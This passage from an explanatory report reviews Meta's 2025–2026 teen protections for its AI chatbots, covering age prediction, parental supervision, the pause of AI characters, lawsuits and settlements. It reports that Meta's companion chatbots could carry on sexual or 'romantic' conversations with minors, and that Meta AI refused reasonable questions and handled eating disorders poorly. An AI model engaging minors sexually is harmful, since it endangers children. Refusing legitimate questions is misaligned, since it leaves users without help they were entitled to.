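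The association argued that its ratings come from independent parents who watch an entire film and weigh its contents in context, while Meta appeared to rely heavily on automation. It feared that parents would lose trust in film ratings if Instagram's system let them down. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied in TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’* that the company had "never claimed" the association's board would assess Instagram content. Meta also argued that its use of the trademark was nominative fair use, which means using a name to refer to the thing it names.

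Meta changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" in December. Meta and the Motion Picture Association settled on 31 March 2026, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta agreed to use the term PG-13 substantially less and to add a disclaimer. Meta now tells parents that the association did not help with the settings and does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram, and that "the experience may not be exactly the same" as with a ratings board. The terms took effect on 15 April, and Meta added the disclaimer to Mosseri and Wang's post the next day.

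Meta said its policies were not changing, so the agreement gave parents a more accurate description of the same protections. It also made clear that Meta, not an outside board, decides whether a chatbot's reply meets the 13+ standard.

### How well Meta can identify teenagers

All these protections depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Meta (2022) described training a model to separate adults from teens aged 13 to 17. The model learns from signals such as when someone opened an account and which posts and profiles they interact with, since people of similar ages tend to interact with similar content. To test it, staff read posts that suggest the writer's age, such as birthday messages, and label each writer an adult or a teen. Meta then compares the model's predictions with these labels for each country.

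Ortutay's *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder* (2026) explained that the model can also use login times, because someone who is offline during school hours may be at school. In May 2026, Meta announced that it would scan photos and videos for signs of age such as height and bone structure. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) pointed out that the person in a photo may not be the account holder and that Meta published no error rates with the announcement. Meta's 2022 explanation had no accuracy figure either.

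The clearest public numbers are limits that Meta has to meet in the future. They come from its August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general, who had accused it of harming children through the design of Instagram and Facebook. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* sets out the maximum share of actual teenagers that Meta may mistake for adults:

| Method | Deadline after the settlement takes effect | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
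|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | 2 years | 5% | 10% |
| Bought from another company | 1 year | 3% | 10% |

At the one-year limit, Meta's own methods could treat 140 of every 1,000 users aged 16 or 17 as adults. Teenagers who get around a check do not count toward the limit, although they may be especially keen to reach an unrestricted chatbot. The digital rights group EFF (2026) noted that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers. Meta could therefore meet its targets partly by putting more adults under teen restrictions.

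Better age predictions would help only if Meta acted on them. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* quotes the states' allegation that data from Meta's own age-estimation algorithms confirmed that millions of Instagram accounts belonged to children under 13. Meta denied the allegations.

### How many parents use supervision

The three new controls also work only if a parent has linked accounts with the teenager and then changes a setting or reads the topics. Meta has not said what share of teenagers have a parent who does this. Mosseri testified in August 2026 that he could not recall the company ever disclosing the percentage of teen accounts with parental controls turned on, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

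The best available estimate of how many families use Instagram's supervision feature is old and comes from anonymous sources. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had enabled supervision, and only a single-digit percentage of their parents had adjusted any settings, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. So fewer than one teenager in 100 had a parent who had used supervision to change a setting.

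Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) says the number of US teens under supervision on Instagram more than doubled in a year. It doesn't give a starting number, so the share of teens supervised could have risen from 3% to 7% or from 20% to 45%.

Use of Meta's other optional tools suggests that the lower range is quite plausible. Internal documents shown at the August 2026 trial put use of Take a Break, which reminds people to stop scrolling, at 1.8%, and use of Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, at 8.7%. Teenagers set these tools themselves, so their use is only a rough guide to what parents do. Mosseri testified that use of one of the tools had since improved significantly. But Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, conceded that Meta knew fewer people would use the tools if they were not on by default.

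### The reception

Meta argued that chatbots should stay available because they can help teenagers learn skills such as coding and graphic design, or understand difficult school subjects. Mosseri and Wang also said that parents already have a lot to deal with and need simple tools. Meta had some evidence that parents like simple settings. Ipsos (2025) surveyed US parents of teens for Meta, including only parents who had heard of Instagram, and 90% said the new film-style content settings would make it easier to understand what their teenager was likely to see. The results Meta reported were about content settings, so they provide little evidence about whether parents wanted their teenagers to have AI characters.

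Larry Magid, who runs the internet safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, described the controls fairly favorably. He argued that most young people have positive experiences with chatbots and that no single approach works for everyone, so parents should decide based on their own child. By this reasoning, a switch each family can set is better than a ban. Magid disclosed that ConnectSafely had received money from Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI.

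In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the controls an "insufficient, reactive concession" and criticized Meta for taking months to introduce them. He said Meta's chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18". If he is right, parental controls are the wrong remedy, because they let parents take a chatbot away without giving them a way to make its advice safer.

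After the 14 October announcement, Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said Meta was trying to reassure parents and forestall legislation, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that also brings lawsuits, later told Tech Policy Press that the 2026 settlement put too much emphasis on parental controls, and that companies should design products that are safe from the start.

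The objection about parents is strong because of the defaults Meta chose. Teenagers get the 13+ content setting unless a parent loosens it, so it still protects those whose parents do nothing. Meta planned the opposite for AI characters, which teenagers would keep unless a parent removed them. If few parents use supervision, the new switch changes little. Meta could have left the characters off until a parent turned them on, which would have given families the same choice. (In January 2026, before releasing the switch, it announced a pause in teenagers' access to the characters.)

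More supervision would also reduce teenagers' privacy. EFF objected that the settlement's version gives parents a lot of information about teenagers' contacts and takes some choices away from teenagers. Showing parents the topics rather than the messages limits this loss of privacy, but a teenager who knows a parent will see the topics may avoid asking about the most sensitive ones.

The plan also fell well short of what some legislators wanted. It let parents decide about AI characters but gave them no way to block the assistant, whereas Markey had wanted Meta to keep minors off all its chatbots for the time being. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, was introduced eleven days after the announcement.

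## What Meta withdrew and what it delivered in 2026

On 23 January 2026, before releasing any of the parental controls it had promised, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters. Mosseri and Wang added a note to their October post saying the company was "temporarily pausing" access worldwide over the coming weeks. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birth date and anyone who claimed to be an adult but was identified by Meta's age prediction as a likely teenager. They could all still use the Meta AI assistant.

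Meta's reason was that it had started building a new version of the characters, and the parental controls would apply to that version. This makes some sense, since controls for the old characters might soon have been useless, but it doesn't explain why teenagers lost the old characters in the meantime when adults did not. In October, Meta had described the few characters open to teenagers as suitable for them. If it still thought so, it could have kept those characters available to teenagers until the new ones were ready.

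In *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, Oreskovic (2026) pointed out that Meta disclosed the pause quietly on a Friday, days before a trial in New Mexico over whether its platforms had put children at risk of sexual exploitation. The timing suggests a connection, though nobody has shown one. Meta gave no date for the new characters, but told TechCrunch that they would have parental controls and keep to subjects like sports and education.

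The pause protected more teenagers than the promised switch would have, because it did not depend on parents using supervision.

### The New Mexico filings

On 26 January, three days after the pause, some of Meta's internal messages became public through the New Mexico case. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it "failed to stem the tide" of sexual material and propositions reaching children. Safety staff had warned in 2024 that Meta's chatbot companions were capable of sexual interactions, and Zuckerberg approved minors' access to them, according to internal documents described in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters story in The Star.

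Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an unnamed employee telling another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision".

The message is good evidence that staff asked for a parental off switch and that managers turned them down. It is weaker evidence that Zuckerberg personally refused the controls, because the employee was passing on managers' account of Zuckerberg's decision. That claim is still an allegation, though quite a plausible one, and a message from Zuckerberg would settle it.

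Read literally, the employee's request also went further than Meta's October promise. "GenAI" would normally include the assistant, which the promised switch left on.

Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents" and said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg barring explicit AIs for younger users. Engadget also reported that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors. But a ban on explicit conversations could still permit the "romantic or sensual" ones that the Content Risk Standards allowed. The reported messages don't show who approved the passages allowing them, a question Hawley asked Meta in August 2025.

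### The New Mexico verdict and remedy

Meta lost the case. In March 2026, jurors found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million (Claims Journal, 2026). In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered a further $567 million for young people's mental health. The New Mexico Department of Justice, which won the case, puts the total at $942 million in its briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) and also reports five years of court-supervised reforms.

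Neither the verdict nor the remedy appears to cover chatbots. The state's main claims were about misleading safety statements, recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design. The reforms in the briefing include time limits for under-18s, no overnight push notifications, hidden like counts and safeguards against sexual extortion, with public reports to the court twice a year. It would be odd for the state to omit a chatbot rule from a list of its achievements, but a slide summary may leave out details of the order, and "strengthened protections for Teen Accounts" could conceivably extend to AI.

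Age checks could have helped indirectly by putting more teenagers under Meta's chatbot restrictions. The briefing lists "rigorous age verification" among the reforms, but a note on the same slide says the court did not require "hard" verification and left that choice to the legislature.

### Topic insights

In April 2026, Meta delivered the first of the promised controls. It announced in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* that parents using supervision on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram could see the topics their teenager had raised with Meta AI in that app over the past seven days. The feature started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and Meta planned to extend it to other countries within weeks. The announcement did not list WhatsApp, where Meta AI is also available.

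Parents see at most ten topics at a time, out of the 16 that Meta uses, but not the teenager's messages or Meta AI's replies. The teenager can see the same list of topics. A topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer, which is useful because the refused question may be the one a parent most wants to know about. But nothing in Meta's description suggests parents are able to tell when this happens.

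The topics are broad, and the sub-topics listed under them don't narrow down what a teenager asked. The April announcement said that parents could tap on a topic to see the categories within it. Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* says that a question about any one sub-topic brings up the main topic and all its possible sub-topics. "Health and Well-being", for example, always appears with physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A parent who sees "substance use" can't tell whether the teenager asked about drugs or a sprained ankle. Some parents will worry needlessly, and others will presumably learn to ignore the list.

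Topic insights may work better as a reason to start a conversation. Meta published suggested questions for parents, developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center, and advised parents to look at the topics with their teenager instead of checking alone. Parents who already talk easily with their teenager will probably get more out of this.

Josh Golin rejected the whole approach in Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026). He said Meta was "once again putting the burden on parents" instead of building a safe product, and should withdraw chatbots for minors altogether. It is true that parents see the list only after the conversation, so it can't improve an answer the teenager has already read. Golin also said the chatbots' main function was to keep young people on the platform by encouraging unhealthy emotional bonds, but the statement included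 no evidence for this. The charge fits the characters, which Meta had already paused for teenagers, better than it fits an assistant that many of them use for homework.

Golin cited an earlier report, co-written by Fairplay, which concluded that nearly two-thirds of the safety tools Meta advertised for Instagram Teen Accounts didn't work or didn't exist. The report came out before topic insights, so it didn't evaluate that feature, but it does give a reason to test it.

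### Alerts about suicide and self-harm

In 2026, Meta began sending parents alerts, which it had not promised in October 2025. The first alerts covered searches. Ortutay (2026) reported in February that Instagram would tell parents enrolled in supervision if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm.

Alerts to parents about teenagers' conversations with Meta AI followed on 16 July, according to *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (Najib and Dunn, 2026). A dedicated AI system flags conversations in which a teenager seems to be at risk, including those with clear but subtle references to self-harm. Someone at Meta reviews each flagged conversation before an alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*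 (2026) that some alerts will therefore be false alarms. Parents also receive advice from experts on how to talk to their teenager.

Meta first offered the search alerts to parents using Instagram supervision in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and said they would be available worldwide by the end of the year. In late October, it extended the alerts to Facebook and said it would also notify parents about conversations with Meta AI (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

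Human review should catch some of the system's mistakes, but it takes time, and Meta did not say how much. It also means a stranger may read a teenager's most private messages. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, which has received money from Meta, said the company had "struck the right balance" between privacy and safety. Whether it did depends partly on how often the system misses a teenager in danger and how often it alarms a parent needlessly, and Meta published neither figure. Outsiders could check some of this with parent-linked test accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did for ChatGPT.

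Meta also said it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that a teenager or adult is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and said it had contacted emergency services more than 19,000 times in the previous year.

The July announcement changed Meta's account of how the assistant should respond. In June, the help page said that Meta AI "will not engage" with teenagers on subjects like suicide and eating disorders. Meta now said it had asked more than 75 clinicians to review answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and that it was using their feedback so the assistant would acknowledge a teenager's feelings and not end the conversation too abruptly. This addresses a real drawback of flat refusals, but it also means that parents who had read the help page would have had the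 wrong idea of what the assistant was meant to do.

### The Meta AI app and Limited Content

Until October 2026, a teenager could avoid topic insights by asking questions in the separate Meta AI app. Meta closed this gap on 5 October. Parents who turn on supervision in the app see the same kind of topic list, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the rollout as global.

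Parents can also switch a teenager in the app from the default 13+ setting to Limited Content, which makes Meta AI decline more kinds of requests. Meta had already applied this setting to AI chats in July for parents who chose it on Instagram. It is the closest thing parents have to a control over what the assistant says. Meta hasn't published a list of the additional subjects it blocks, so parents have to choose it largely on trust. It will probably also block more questions that are reasonable, like those Meta AI was already refusing in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests.

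### What a parent would learn about extreme dieting

Suppose a 15-year-old in the United States, whose Instagram account has the right birth date, asks Meta AI for an extreme diet.

In September 2025, a parent using supervision would have learned almost nothing about a teenager's conversation with an AI about food or weight. Parents could see how much time a teenager spent in the app and, Meta says, whether the teenager was chatting with AIs on Instagram, but neither would have revealed the topic.

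By May 2026, the parent would probably have seen "Health and Well-being" or "Lifestyle" in the list of topics, even if Meta AI had refused to help. Neither label is much of a warning. Meta's help page does not list dieting as a sub-topic, and Meta also uses "Lifestyle", which includes food and drink, for a question about an easy after-school snack. If the teenager had used the Meta AI app instead of Instagram, the parent would have seen nothing.

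In November 2026, the parent would have seen the same broad label. If they had turned on supervision in the Meta AI app, they would also have seen it for a question asked there. A question about dieting would not normally trigger an alert, because Meta's alerts are for suicide and self-harm. If the teenager had also written about wanting to get hurt, the parent should have received one. Choosing Limited Content might have made a refusal more likely, but the parent would not have learned any more about the question.

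If the parent had not set up supervision, Meta would have told them nothing on any of these dates. The teenager would have depended entirely on Meta AI's answers, and Meta AI did badly on eating disorders in the 2025 tests.

### The agreement with attorneys general

On 26 August 2026, Meta announced an agreement with a group of attorneys general to end a federal trial that had begun eight days earlier. Meta counted 52 attorneys general in the group, while the California Attorney General's Office counted 51. According to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), the states accused Meta of harmful design, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting personal data from children under 13 without proper parental consent.

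Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years, but about $5.3 billion of that depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar protections and making matching payments. The agreement needed a court's approval. Its main protections for teenagers are a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours.

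The summary of the terms in Meta (2026) contains nothing specific to AI chatbots. The time limit and the night block might not reduce chatbot use much, because both exempt direct messaging. Teenagers can talk to Meta AI in Instagram's message inbox, and it is unclear from the summary whether this counts as messaging. If it does, teenagers could still talk to the assistant after using up their two hours, even during the night block.

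Some terms could help indirectly. The limits on mistaking teenagers for adults would bring more teenagers under Meta's chatbot restrictions, and Meta must encourage parents to set up supervision. Meta must also keep its 13+ content settings, which it says apply to conversations with Meta AI. An independent auditor will test compliance every year for five years. The full agreement's definition of content will determine whether the auditor reviews what the assistant tells teenagers. The summary describes only the experience on Instagram and Facebook.

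New Mexico stayed out of the agreement. Torrez said it did not go as far as what the state had already won in court (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The difference seems to matter little for chatbots, since neither outcome is known to include a rule about them. On the day of the agreement, though, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser said AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

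### The October 2025 promises in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have brought AI characters back for teenagers. It also has not announced a way for parents to switch off the Meta AI assistant, and never promised one. Parents can choose the Limited Content setting for the assistant, or limit the time a teenager spends in the apps that contain it.

| What Meta promised in October 2025 | Status in early December 2026 |
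|---|---|
| Parents can switch off all one-on-one chats with AI characters | Meta has not released the switch. It paused the characters for all teens instead, and says the new version will have parental controls. |
| Parents can block individual AI characters | Meta has not released this control, and teens currently have no characters to block. |
| Parents can see the topics a teen discusses with AI characters | Meta has not released this, and the pause leaves nothing to report. |
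| Parents can see the topics a teen discusses with the Meta AI assistant | Meta released this in April 2026 and extended it to the Meta AI app in October. |
| The new controls start reaching Instagram early in 2026 | Topic insights arrived in April. The controls for characters have no release date. |
| The Limited Content setting further restricts AI conversations from 2026 | Meta applied it through Instagram in July and added it to the Meta AI app in October. |
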